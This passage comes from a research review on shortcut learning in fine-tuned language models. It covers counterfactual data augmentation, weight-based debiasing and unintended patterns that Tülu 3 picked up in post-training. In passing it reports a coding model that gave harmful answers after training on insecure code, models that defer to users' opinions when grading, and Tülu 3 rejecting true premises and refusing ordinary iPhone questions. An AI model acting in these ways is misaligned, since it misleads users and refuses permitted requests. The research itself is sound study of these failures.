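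Exceptions make up one in twenty examples here, a much larger share than in MNLI, where the 727 complete-overlap exceptions that Tu and colleagues studied are 0.2 per cent of the data. But there are fewer of them, about 175 solutions and 100 biographies. The shortcuts are also easier to use, since a sentence stating the answer takes less work to read than a mathematical proof, and the models made many grading errors even after balanced training.

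Longer training might also have helped, as it helped BERT on HANS. Matton and colleagues trained the models for six epochs and kept the version from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. If the validation data had the same skew as the training data, that choice would favour a model that relied on the shortcut.

Some of the failure on math predates fine-tuning. The untuned models already tended to agree with the user, scoring 0.948 when the opinions were helpful and 0.113 when they were misleading, and fine-tuning on skewed data did little to discourage this. The occupation results are better evidence that fine-tuning itself can teach a shortcut, because skewed training cut the untuned models' score on the reversed test from 0.762 to 0.378.

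### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton and colleagues designed a remedy that leaves the trained model alone. For each test input, an editor makes one version for every possible value of the shortcut. The model scores each version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(τ(x, s)),

where τ(x, s) is the input x edited so that the shortcut has the value s, M is the model's predicted probability and the weights wₛ add up to 1. In the math task, the model would grade the same solution three times, once with each opinion. Whatever opinion the user actually gave no longer matters, as long as the weights don't depend on it.

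Averaging with equal weights raised AUROC on the reversed tests from 0.077 to 0.676 for math and from 0.378 to 0.945 for occupation, where it matched the score after balanced training. So the models trained on skewed biographies had learned to recognise the two occupations about as well as the others had, but relying on gender lowered their scores. On math, the average stayed well below the 0.791 from balanced training, which suggests that the models had also learned less about grading from the skewed data. When 75 per cent of examples followed the pattern, averaging closed the whole gap with balanced training on math.

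Small differences between these scores may be noise, because each model had only one training run per condition. On the biographies, for example, averaging gave a lower score at 75 per cent (0.886) than at 95 per cent, for no obvious reason.

Equal weights can give a good ranking and still give bad probabilities. Under the paper's assumptions, changing the shortcut shifts a model's log-odds by a fixed amount,

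λ(s) = log [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)],

where y = 1 means the solution is correct. Suppose a solution looks equally likely to be correct or incorrect. With the 95 per cent pattern, the model would give it a 95 per cent chance of being correct after "correct" or "unsure", and 5 per cent after "incorrect". The average is 65 per cent, so the method would accept the solution. By the same calculation, it would reject a solution only if the mathematics alone implied less than about a 13 per cent chance of being correct. That may be why accuracy was only 52.1 per cent, barely above chance, despite the much better ranking. With two genders the shifts cancel at the midpoint, and accuracy on the biographies was 86.8 per cent.

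Better weights would reflect how often each shortcut value appeared with similar content in training. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. The estimates worked when the models had learned to predict the input as well as the label. With these models, the weighted average scored 0.745 on math, above the 0.688 from balanced training. The estimates worked badly for models trained only on labels, so the full method first runs three checks on unlabelled test inputs and returns to equal weights if any of them fails.

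As with other label-preserving edits, someone has to know the shortcut in advance, and the method can't handle words like "not" that often decide the label. Every new input also needs its own edits and several runs of the model.

### Looking for the shortcut in the weights

Two other methods try to remove a shortcut without naming it. Both examine the change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix of weights, ΔW, and write it as a sum of simple components ordered by size:

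ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Sun and Troitskii deleted the smallest components. They tested models with 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, QQP and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In all twelve combinations, the method narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that break it, by 23 to 68 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. These are best-case figures because they come from the cut-off that gave the largest reduction in each case, and finding it required labelled groups.

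In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) target the largest component instead. They fine-tune a model once, record the largest component at each site, and then start again while blocking updates in that direction. In one test, training a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code had led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method removed all the harmful answers and kept 98 per cent of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task.

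The two methods rest on opposite assumptions about how strong the shortcut is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the unwanted pattern is present in every example and influences the model more than the task does. Sun and Troitskii expect shortcuts to be weaker and less consistent than the task. In their marker experiment, where the shortcut was perfectly consistent, deleting small components reduced the bias only by returning the model towards its state before fine-tuning. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is may not know which assumption holds. Neither paper compares its method with adding CAD.

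### Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, do report results by model size. They fine-tuned BERT-base and three Llama models on Yelp reviews with five ratings, short comments with four emotions, and beer reviews rated for how the beer feels in the mouth. In the first two datasets, they linked the labels to one of five features:

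- the word "honestly";
- any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning;
- a sentence saying that the author wrote the text in a certain country or city;
- formal or casual language;
- the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

In the Yelp data with the strongest pattern, "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of two-star reviews and all five-star reviews. In the beer data, the label was linked either to the reviewer's opinion of the aroma or to whether the review also discussed aroma or appearance.

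The table shows how many points each model lost when the test reversed the pattern, calculated from its scores on the two tests. The scores are macro F1, an average over the labels that penalizes both missed and false predictions.

| Data and shortcut | BERT-base | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 31 | 4 | 56 | 10 |
| Yelp, similar phrases | 20 | 6 | 14 | 1 |
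| Yelp, country or city | 33 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Yelp, formal or casual | 22 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| Yelp, author's style | 33 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 48 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| Emotions, similar phrases | 34 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Emotions, country or city | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotions, formal or casual | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Emotions, author's style | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Beer, aroma or appearance | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
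| Beer, opinion of aroma | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The Llama models lost less than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons. This fits Premise 1, but the models differ in many ways besides size. Zhou and colleagues also updated all of BERT's weights but only a small set of added weights in the Llama models.

Within the Llama 2 family, the 13B model lost more than the 7B model in eight rows, less in three and the same in one. Its 56-point loss on "honestly" is the largest in the table, but Zhou and colleagues don't mark it as statistically significant, probably because repeated runs differed widely. Llama 3 8B, which had more pretraining data than Llama 2 7B, lost more in seven rows and less in five. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at detecting subtle patterns, including misleading ones. The reviewer's opinion of the aroma is a plausible example, since a model has to detect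 that opinion in the passage before it can be misled by it.

Differences of a few points between the Llama models may mean little. On the Yelp test with "honestly", Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 71.9 per cent but a macro F1 of only 51.4. The two should be close because the five ratings are equally common, but a few malformed answers, counted as extra labels, could produce such a gap.

More exceptions helped these models too. When Zhou and colleagues weakened the link between "honestly" and emotion, so that the word appeared in 60 per cent of the "excitement" examples instead of all of them, Llama 2 7B's loss of accuracy fell from 49 to 11 points and BERT's fell from 71 to 5.5. The larger model had a clear advantage only when the link was strongest. If it were better at learning from exceptions, one would expect the opposite, but Llama's results varied too much between runs to support a firm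 conclusion.

### Counterfactuals for Gemma 3 12B

*Macro* trained Gemma 3 12B on label-flipping edits, which neither Matton and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues did. It used two topic-classification datasets in seven languages, SIB200 (general sentences) and TAXI1500 (Bible verses). The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | SIB200 | TAXI1500 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 87.8 | 49.0 |
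| Originals | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| Originals and *Macro* counterfactuals | 93.1 | 77.2 |

These gains are tiny. The score increments imply 204 test sentences per language in SIB200 and 111 test verses per language in TAXI1500, so the counterfactuals led to about nine more correct answers out of 1,428 on SIB200 and three more out of 777 on TAXI1500. Accuracy on TAXI1500 rose in three languages and fell in four.

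The gain may have been small partly because many edited verses had the wrong label. Gemma wrote each edit to reach a new label, and the edit was kept if Gemma itself then predicted that label. But before fine-tuning, Gemma classified only about half of the ordinary verses correctly. The small gain therefore doesn't show that a model of this size can't benefit from good counterfactuals.

*Macro* could also have missed a benefit because it used only the original test sets, on which a shortcut usually gives the right answer. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) used both original and counterfactual tests for the task of identifying sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. Adding counterfactuals raised accuracy from 87.2 to 88.4 per cent on the original test and from 62.8 to 74.6 per cent on counterfactual pairs. Some of the larger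 gain may come from familiarity with edited text, as in the first CAD experiments.

Even on edited test data, the benefit of augmentation depends on the task. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used human-written counterfactuals as an out-of-distribution test and found that augmentation generally made models more robust on SIB200. On XNLI, a multilingual version of NLI, it consistently made them less robust in English, though training on counterfactuals in several languages helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. The loss in English resembles the harm earlier researchers found when they trained BERT and RoBERTa on edited NLI pairs.

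No published study appears to have compared training on CAD with training on the same number of ordinary examples across several sizes of one current model family. In much of the recent work, large models write the counterfactuals and smaller models are trained on them. *Truth or Twist?* (2025), for example, fine-tuned BERT on 500 examples with and without added counterfactuals from a larger model, so the two training sets differed in size. The missing experiment could use the 8,300 pairs of human-edited NLI data, which are public, and Qwen 2.5, which comes in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It would need new test pairs, because these models may have seen the old ones in pretraining.

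## Counterfactuals written by large models to train smaller ones

Large language models can write edits much more cheaply than people can, which weakens the objection that CAD costs too much. But they can also write new examples cheaply, so CAD is still worthwhile only if training on an edit improves a model more than training on a new example would.

### How DISCO makes its edits

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to edit SNLI pairs and trained a smaller model on the result. Their method has six steps:

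1. They select ambiguous SNLI pairs, on which a model's predictions keep changing during training.
2. A parser splits the premise into phrases, and a program replaces one phrase with a blank.
3. GPT-3 fills the blank so that the pair should get a chosen new label. It does this for every phrase in turn, because nobody knows beforehand which phrase can change the label.
4. Simple rules discard text that repeats the prompt or the original sentences. They also discard edits that rely on a common negation word or leave the two sentences with too many words in common.
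5. A teacher model checks the remaining edits. It is a version of DeBERTa with 1.3 billion parameters, already trained on several NLI datasets.
6. The student, RoBERTa-large, trains on the edits that pass.

The teacher measures how far the edit raises the probability of the new label:

Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H),

where P is the original premise, P′ the edited one, H the hypothesis and l′ the new label. A large Δ suggests that the edit worked. The rules about negation and shared words target two shortcuts that Joshi and He had found in human CAD.

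Crowdworkers then labelled a sample of 510 edits without seeing the originals. Their majority label matched the intended one 83.1 per cent of the time, essentially the same as the 82.6 per cent for human CAD. GPT-3 was worse than people at turning entailments into contradictions (78.5 against 86.4 per cent) and better at the reverse (92.4 against 82.3 per cent). Its edits were also far more varied, scoring 0.23 on Self-BLEU, a measure of repetition within a set of texts, against 0.79 for the human edits.

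### DISCO against other training data

Chen and colleagues evaluated RoBERTa-large on seven robustness tests, including HANS and a large stress test with distracting text and spelling noise. To test it on text from other sources, they used QNLI, a dataset made from questions about Wikipedia, and the harder part of MNLI. They compared DISCO with human CAD and three other kinds of added data. Tailor makes fixed types of edit, WANLI consists of new pairs that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, and Z-aug generates new pairs and filters out biased ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, weighting the robustness tests equally and the two halves of MNLI equally.

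| Training data | Pairs | Robustness | MNLI, hard part | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| Part of SNLI, human CAD | 108,330 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Part of SNLI, Tailor | 192,457 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Part of SNLI, DISCO | 165,418 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| DISCO alone | 75,000 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 64.5 |
| All of SNLI, WANLI | 652,252 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
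| All of SNLI, Z-aug | 1,142,475 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 75.0 |

Adding DISCO raised the robustness average by 5.1 points, compared with 3.0 for human CAD. Chen and colleagues report a larger gain of 6.5 points for DISCO, which matches an average weighted by the number of examples in each test. The stress test alone makes up 63 per cent of that average's weight. On HANS, DISCO raised accuracy only from 65.8 to 70.1 per cent, while human CAD left it unchanged.

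The comparison with human CAD does not control for dataset size, because DISCO added about 65,000 pairs and human CAD about 8,000. But more ordinary SNLI data would probably not have matched DISCO. Training on all of SNLI, which has 449,000 more ordinary pairs than the smaller SNLI set, gave no better results on MNLI and much worse results on QNLI.

That still doesn't prove that the reversed labels were responsible. The teacher had trained on MNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI as well as SNLI, so its choices could pass on information about how those datasets assign labels. Extra SNLI pairs contain no such information. A fairer control would be new pairs that GPT-3 wrote and the same teacher filtered.

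### Edits that fail to change the label

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits for training classifiers to detect sexism and hate speech. The machine edits came from ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, an editing program built on GPT-2. Every classifier trained on the same amount of data. Edits made up half of the counterfactually augmented training examples for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

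Training RoBERTa with human edits, rather than only on originals, improved its results on nearly all test sets from other sources but worsened them on the original source. This size-matched result, on tasks other than NLI, favours CAD. ChatGPT's edits were second best, close behind human ones, while those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice generalised poorly. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

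The main weakness of the machine edits was that many did not change the label. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still sexist. Sen and colleagues had assumed that every edit reversed the label, as a fully automatic system would. When two of them checked 600 machine edits by hand, they found wrong labels on 57 per cent of the sexism edits and 70 per cent of the hate speech edits. ChatGPT's error rates were 14 per cent for sexism and 42 per cent for hate speech.

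These results are for 2023 models, and later ones probably follow the instruction more reliably. But human checking has also become inexpensive. Chen and colleagues paid crowdworkers 30 cents for every ten examples, so three independent labels cost about 9 cents per edit. A developer could have a model write the edits and people verify all of them for much less than the original CAD project paid.

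Most recent systems use automatic checks instead. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* describes CAVE-ABSA, which edits reviews that mention several aspects of a product. Each edit must reverse the opinion of one aspect and leave the others unchanged. It must also be short, fluent, close to the original in meaning and free of contradictions. A careless edit of "The trackpad is nice and smooth" might call the trackpad "poor and smooth", which has no clear label.

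The checks matter for training. Edits from a plain prompt raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs by 5.9 points, while the full CAVE-ABSA system, with more careful editing and filtering, raised it by 11.8. The system kept 69 per cent of the candidates it generated, and 4.6 per cent of those were contradictory. Without the contradiction check, it would have kept 75 per cent, and 13.8 per cent of those would have been contradictory.

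A model that checks its own counterfactual edits may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) therefore uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to write counterfactual pairs and DeepSeek-R1 to audit them. Even a separate checker tends to reject correct edits that it misinterprets, and the smaller model might have learned the most from those edits.

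### A fixed number of training examples

*COFFEQA* holds the number of examples fixed. It uses knowledge distillation to train student models to answer questions from a passage. The student learns from both the correct answers and the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to each possible next word. The teacher-student pairs are T5-large (770 million parameters) with T5-base (220 million), and Qwen 2.5 7B with the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

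GPT-4o-mini writes the counterfactuals. It replaces the answer with another of the same type, such as a different person or date, and changes the passage to support it. The teacher then gives each edit a difficulty score:

[L(A′ | Q, C′) / L(A′ | Q)] / (F + δ).

Here L is the teacher's loss on the new answer A′, first with the question Q and the edited passage C′, then with the question alone. F measures the overlap between A′ and the teacher's own answer, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *COFFEQA* keeps edits that score 0.3 or less. When the teacher's answer matches A′ exactly, this means the passage must cut the teacher's loss by at least about 70 per cent compared with the question alone. The best results came at thresholds of 0.2 to 0.3, while the strictest threshold tested, 0.1, gave almost no benefit over ordinary training.

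The training sets have 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 examples. Each size has two versions, one with only ordinary examples and one made up of half ordinary examples and half their counterfactuals. The table shows the average F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) over all five sizes under standard distillation.

| Test data | T5-base, ordinary | T5-base, half edits | Qwen 1.5B, ordinary | Qwen 1.5B, half edits |
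|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training (five datasets) | 66.42 | 69.27 | 66.21 | 67.72 |
| Other sources (three datasets) | 53.35 | 54.52 | 57.09 | 57.77 |
| Passages with altered answers | 66.72 | 69.55 | 49.23 | 53.55 |

Counterfactuals improved every average, but on other sources the gains were only 1.2 points for T5 and 0.7 for Qwen. With 16 training examples, counterfactuals lowered Qwen's score on other sources from 58.9 to 58.1. The 58.9 it scored with ordinary examples was also higher than its average with counterfactuals across all five training-set sizes.

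The ordinary examples in this comparison were an unusually poor choice. *COFFEQA* picks those on which the teacher is least certain between its two most likely words, because a small edit should be enough to change the teacher's answer. In the same paper, such examples were the worst for distillation. The researchers sorted ordinary examples into three groups by the teacher's certainty and trained a student on 100 from each. The average F1 was 66.0 for the least certain group and 72 to 73 for the other two. The student was apparently T5, which reached only 68.0 with 128 examples, half of them counterfactuals.

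Adding more of these uncertain examples made the students worse. T5's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 61.9 per cent with 16 ordinary examples to 60.8 with 32 and 55.6 with 256. With 16 ordinary examples and 16 counterfactuals, it was 64.2 per cent. The counterfactuals therefore helped, unlike extra ordinary examples of the same difficult kind. But a developer who could choose easier ordinary examples might do better without any counterfactuals.

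The smaller gain for Qwen doesn't show that larger students need counterfactuals less, because the two students differ in much more than size. They have different architectures and pretraining data, and they learned from different teachers. The teacher also decides which edits to keep, so their training sets differed too. On passages with altered answers, Qwen gained more than T5 (4.3 points versus 2.8). A clean comparison would train several sizes of Qwen on the same examples with the same teacher.

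### Edited tests and other sources of text

Qwen improved most on altered passages, the test most similar to the counterfactual training data. As in the first CAD experiments, part of that gain may come from familiarity with edited text.

Román Jaimes (2025) reports a particularly large gain of this kind in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. He first looked for two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses that predict a label. For example, "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the label "contradiction". GPT-5-mini then edited the premises paired with these hypotheses, leaving the hypotheses unchanged, so that each phrase occurred equally often with the old label and a new one. Both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve every edit.

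The student was ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model that had already trained on SNLI. Román Jaimes continued its training on 14,631 originals, their edits and an equal number of random SNLI pairs, which he replaced after every pass. The model then classified both the original and the edit correctly in 81.0 per cent of test pairs, up from 63.5 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell only from 89.4 to 88.4 per cent, compared with a fall to 84.1 per cent when the random pairs were left out.

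The 468 test edits came from the same system as the training edits, and there was no test on another dataset. The system turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so the correct label for an edited pair is never neutral. A student that learned to choose neutral less often would score higher without understanding the sentences any better. The models that approved the edits were also told to assume that anything missing from the premise is absent from the scene, so many pairs that would be neutral elsewhere count as contradictions.

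*SALAD* tested both kinds of performance with RoBERTa-large. The table shows how many points each set of edits added to the score from training on the original examples alone. People wrote the edited test examples. CORE is a set of edits that GPT-3 wrote with the help of retrieved text.

| Task and added edits | Edited test examples | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, human CAD | +42.6 | +2.1 |
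| Sentiment, human CAD | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Sentiment, CORE | +2.9 | +4.3 |
| NLI, human CAD | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| NLI, DISCO | +8.8 | −5.6 |

A gain on edited examples doesn't predict the gain on other sources. In sexism detection, the gain on edited examples was twenty times as large as the gain on other sources. On NLI, DISCO produced a substantial gain on edits written by people, so familiarity with GPT-3's style can't explain it. But accuracy on the hard part of MNLI fell from 73.6 to 68.0 per cent. The losses occurred even though CAD had the advantage of more training data than the originals alone.

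Chen and colleagues had found that DISCO improved accuracy on the same MNLI tests. They added it to 100,000 ordinary pairs, whereas *SALAD* started from the much smaller set of seeds in the original CAD project. But their model trained on DISCO alone also scored 79.4 per cent, so a lack of ordinary pairs can't be the whole explanation. Differences in the number of edits or training settings may account for the rest.

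A simpler explanation for the gains on sentiment is that almost any added variety may help when there are only 1,707 original reviews for training. *SALAD* also tested a method that randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words without changing the label. This raised average accuracy on the four outside sources by 4.8 points, more than either set of counterfactuals did.

How a model trains on the edits also matters. When *SALAD* added its GPT-written edits to the NLI data, accuracy on MNLI was 68.8 per cent, about 5 points lower than with the originals alone. Its full method also used copies of the originals with some unimportant words masked, and a contrastive loss that kept each original close to its masked copy and away from its edit. This raised accuracy to 74.5 per cent.

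### What small students can show about large models

Machine-written edits can help a student model because the reversed labels direct it to robust features, and because the data transfer knowledge from the models that wrote and checked the edits. A student as capable as those models would have little of this knowledge left to learn, so the total gain could shrink as students grow, even if reversing labels helped all of them equally.

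In *COBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) also tested paraphrases written by a large model, which makes it possible to separate these effects. Their own method breaks a text into short statements, changes the ones that decide the label and has a large model write a new text from the result. This allows much freer rewriting than CAD. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sentiment and NLI datasets.

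| Training data | BERT | T5 | DeBERTaV3 | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.2 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 91.4 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| Originals and label-changing rewrites | 92.9 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 94.3 |

Compared with the originals alone, the rewrites added 4.7 points for BERT and only 2.8 for ModernBERT, the strongest of the four models. Most of that difference comes from how much the two models gained from machine-written text in general, so it is weak support for the argument that better models need CAD less. The rewrites' advantage over paraphrases was 1.5 points for BERT, 2.4 for T5, 2.0 for DeBERTaV3 and 1.3 for ModernBERT, with no steady decline. All of these tests used the same sources as the training data, so they don't measure OOD performance.

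The large model can also be used directly, without a student. In Sen and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT, given a few solved examples, often classified harmful language better than RoBERTa trained on CAD. ChatGPT may have seen some of the older test sets in training, since it did poorly on a sexism dataset published after its release. Where a large model does perform well without task training, a small student needs CAD because of its size, and that need is little evidence that the task itself requires CAD.

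A large model that can help a student may still rely on a shortcut itself. Before distillation, *COFFEQA* fine-tuned its teachers on 55,000 to 94,000 ordinary examples from each dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's F1 then fell from 76.4 with the original passages to 32.2 with passages that supported a different answer. T5-large's F1 fell only from 69.3 to 60.6. Qwen also lost more than T5 on the other four datasets.

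Qwen probably memorized many of the real answers during pretraining and gave those instead of reading the passage. If so, its greater knowledge made it more likely to rely on memory, and ordinary fine-tuning did little to change this because the memorized answer was usually correct. Counterfactual passages are a natural remedy because their answers differ from the memorized ones. *COFFEQA* used them to train only the 1.5-billion-parameter student, not the 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student's average score on altered passages rose by 4.3 points.

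## Unintended patterns in post-trained models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

Most of the fine-tuning experiments so far trained a model for a single task. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude go through post-training, in which developers train a pretrained model to do many things, such as follow instructions, write code and refuse harmful requests. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the usual open recipe of 2024 as supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning has since become more important, and some developers now train several specialist models and merge them.

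The supervised stage usually combines many datasets, each collected for one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these datasets chunks in *Chunky Post-Training*. If a surface feature is common in one chunk and rare in the others, a model may learn to produce that chunk's behaviour whenever the feature appears. In the causal account Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give of such links, the curator's purpose determines both the task and the incidental style of the examples, so the two always occur together in that dataset.

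Most of the evidence about what causes unintended patterns comes from Tülu 3, a family of assistants that the research institute Ai2 built from Llama 3.1. Ai2 released the training data, including about 940,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, so outsiders can search it for the source of a strange answer.

### Formal words and computer code

Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in one coding dataset.

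Murray and colleagues built a tool to find such links. The tool identifies what is wrong with an unwanted answer (here, extensive code) and retrieves the 1,000 closest matches among descriptions of the training answers. It then counts which features recur in the prompts that led to those answers. Formal, elaborate vocabulary appeared in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. This count is only a clue, because it isn't adjusted for how common each feature is in the data as a whole.

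Tests with edited questions provide better evidence. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8 per cent of the supervised data. About 23 per cent of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics sets. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, appears in 65 per cent of the dataset's answers. Tülu 3 has no access to Python when it answers, so it can only make up the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another source without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50 per cent more often and got fewer answers right.

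They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, many of which call for a one-word answer. The rewritten questions didn't ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed little on the same questions, so the new layout hadn't made the questions themselves much harder.

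### Questions about inventions

The clearest experiment on what causes these patterns concerns CoCoNot, a dataset that contributes about 11,000 prompts to Tülu 3's training mix. In these prompts, the model should challenge what the user assumes. About 250 ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the training answer is that Watt did not invent it. After training on this mix, Tülu 3 also rejected true premises in questions of the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he did not invent it.

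Two features of the training questions predict a rejection: the falsity of the claim, which is robust, and the form "When did X invent Y?", which is spurious. If nearly every question of that form contains a false claim, a model can fit the data with either feature, and recognising the form requires no knowledge of who invented what.

Murray and colleagues tested this by training models on mixes with different numbers of examples that reject a false invention and examples that accept a true one. They then measured how often each model rejected true claims. Removing false-claim examples or adding true-claim examples reduced this error. They report these rates only in graphs. With every mix, the model still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims.

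That last figure matters because a model could wrongly reject fewer true claims just by agreeing with everything. These models still rejected false claims while accepting more true ones, so they must have relied more on the facts. They probably had most of the relevant knowledge already, since a few hundred questions about inventions could hardly have taught it to them.

A second experiment removed the rest of CoCoNot and again varied the number of false-claim examples. Models trained without it rejected fewer true claims overall. The error therefore had two sources: the form of the question, and a more general tendency to contradict the user that came from thousands of examples about other subjects. Balancing only the invention questions might leave some of that tendency in place.

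Other small groups of examples had similar effects. Tülu 3 learned from only 220 prompts that Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models too. Several examples contain refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the trained model refuses ordinary questions about that phone.

### Counterfactuals without minimal edits

A CAD editor could reverse the answer to the Watt question by changing "James Watt" to "the Wright brothers". The true-claim examples in this experiment did not have to match the false ones so closely, and could name any inventor and any invention. They still work as counterfactuals because they keep the form of the question while reversing the correct behaviour.

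In Joshi and He's linear model, a spurious feature loses its weight when it no longer correlates with the label or the robust features. That can happen without pairing each example with an edited version of itself, but pairing also balances features that nobody thought of. If most of the false claims named famous engineers and most of the true ones named obscure chemists, a model could learn to reject claims about engineers. With minimal edits that changed only the invention, each inventor's name would appear in both true and false claims.

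Someone also had to notice the problem before adding the true-claim examples. Small edits to all 250 questions would have balanced the form even if no one had noticed the problem, since editors would almost certainly have left the form unchanged.

Balancing was practical here because few examples contained the spurious feature. The 250 false-claim questions are less than 0.03 per cent of the supervised prompts, so another 250 could balance them without noticeably enlarging the dataset. Word overlap in QQP was much more common, which may be one reason BERT needed thousands of added PAWS pairs. The lack of a size-matched control is also less of a concern than in the NLI experiments, because adding a few hundred unrelated prompts to 940,000 would probably have changed nothing.

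Murray and colleagues tried another kind of edit on a much larger pattern. Tülu 3 often ends its solution to a two-part mathematics problem with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples pair the two-part format with this phrase, and when a prompt has that format, the answer includes the phrase 93 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the problems and deleted the phrase from some of the answers. Models trained with more of the edited answers used the phrase less, and a model fine-tuned without the phrase never used it.

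Unlike a CAD edit, this edit changed the output and left the input alone. It worked, but nothing in a problem determines whether the phrase belongs, so the model had no robust feature to learn. It had only learned roughly how often to use the phrase.

### Three sizes trained on the same data

Tülu 3 has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three had the same supervised data and similar post-training, so a comparison between them comes close to isolating parameter count, over a fifty-fold range. Murray and colleagues measured three patterns that the models could have picked up from that data:

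- Questions in Malay or Indonesian get short answers.
- The words "Write a Python function" lead to code with no introductory sentence.
- A mathematics problem with a character's backstory gets a particular format of solution.

For each pattern, the researchers added the triggering feature to ordinary prompts and measured how much more often the behaviour appeared. For instance, they asked in English and in Malay how many planets the solar system has. The English answer listed the planets and mentioned Pluto, while the Malay answer gave only the number.

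The smallest model overfitted to the patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. The researchers saw no obvious trend with size and concluded that scaling does not greatly affect this kind of learning. They plot the differences for each model but do not list the values.

The 8-billion-parameter model's position may partly reflect how the patterns were chosen. This model was the test bed, and if the patterns were found by examining it, they were more likely to be ones it showed strongly.

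This result is evidence against the idea that scale alone removes accidental patterns. It is much weaker evidence about Premise 1, the claim that stronger models generalise better from minority examples. Short answers in Malay and code without an introduction aren't wrong, and a larger model that fits its training data more closely should reproduce such habits at least as faithfully as a smaller one. A test of Premise 1 would need data in which a robust feature competes with the spurious one, with some exceptions that distinguish the two.

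The invention questions meet those requirements, but the balancing experiment does not compare the three sizes. Repeating it with the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models would show whether they need fewer true-claim examples than the 8-billion-parameter model. If all three needed about the same number, balanced data would remain useful even for very large models.

Later stages of training generally did not remove the patterns. Ai2 released a version of each model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. Murray and colleagues followed three patterns through these versions of the 8-billion-parameter model and found that each stage could strengthen or weaken them, in ways they couldn't predict. The link between LaTeX and SymPy persisted even after RLVR on mathematics problems, although the made-up output often led to wrong answers.

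### Searching for failures in commercial models

Commercial models from late 2025 make similar mistakes. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked their son in his room as a riddle. GPT-5.1 turned a few remarks about what to do in different weather into a Python program, perhaps because they repeated the word "if".

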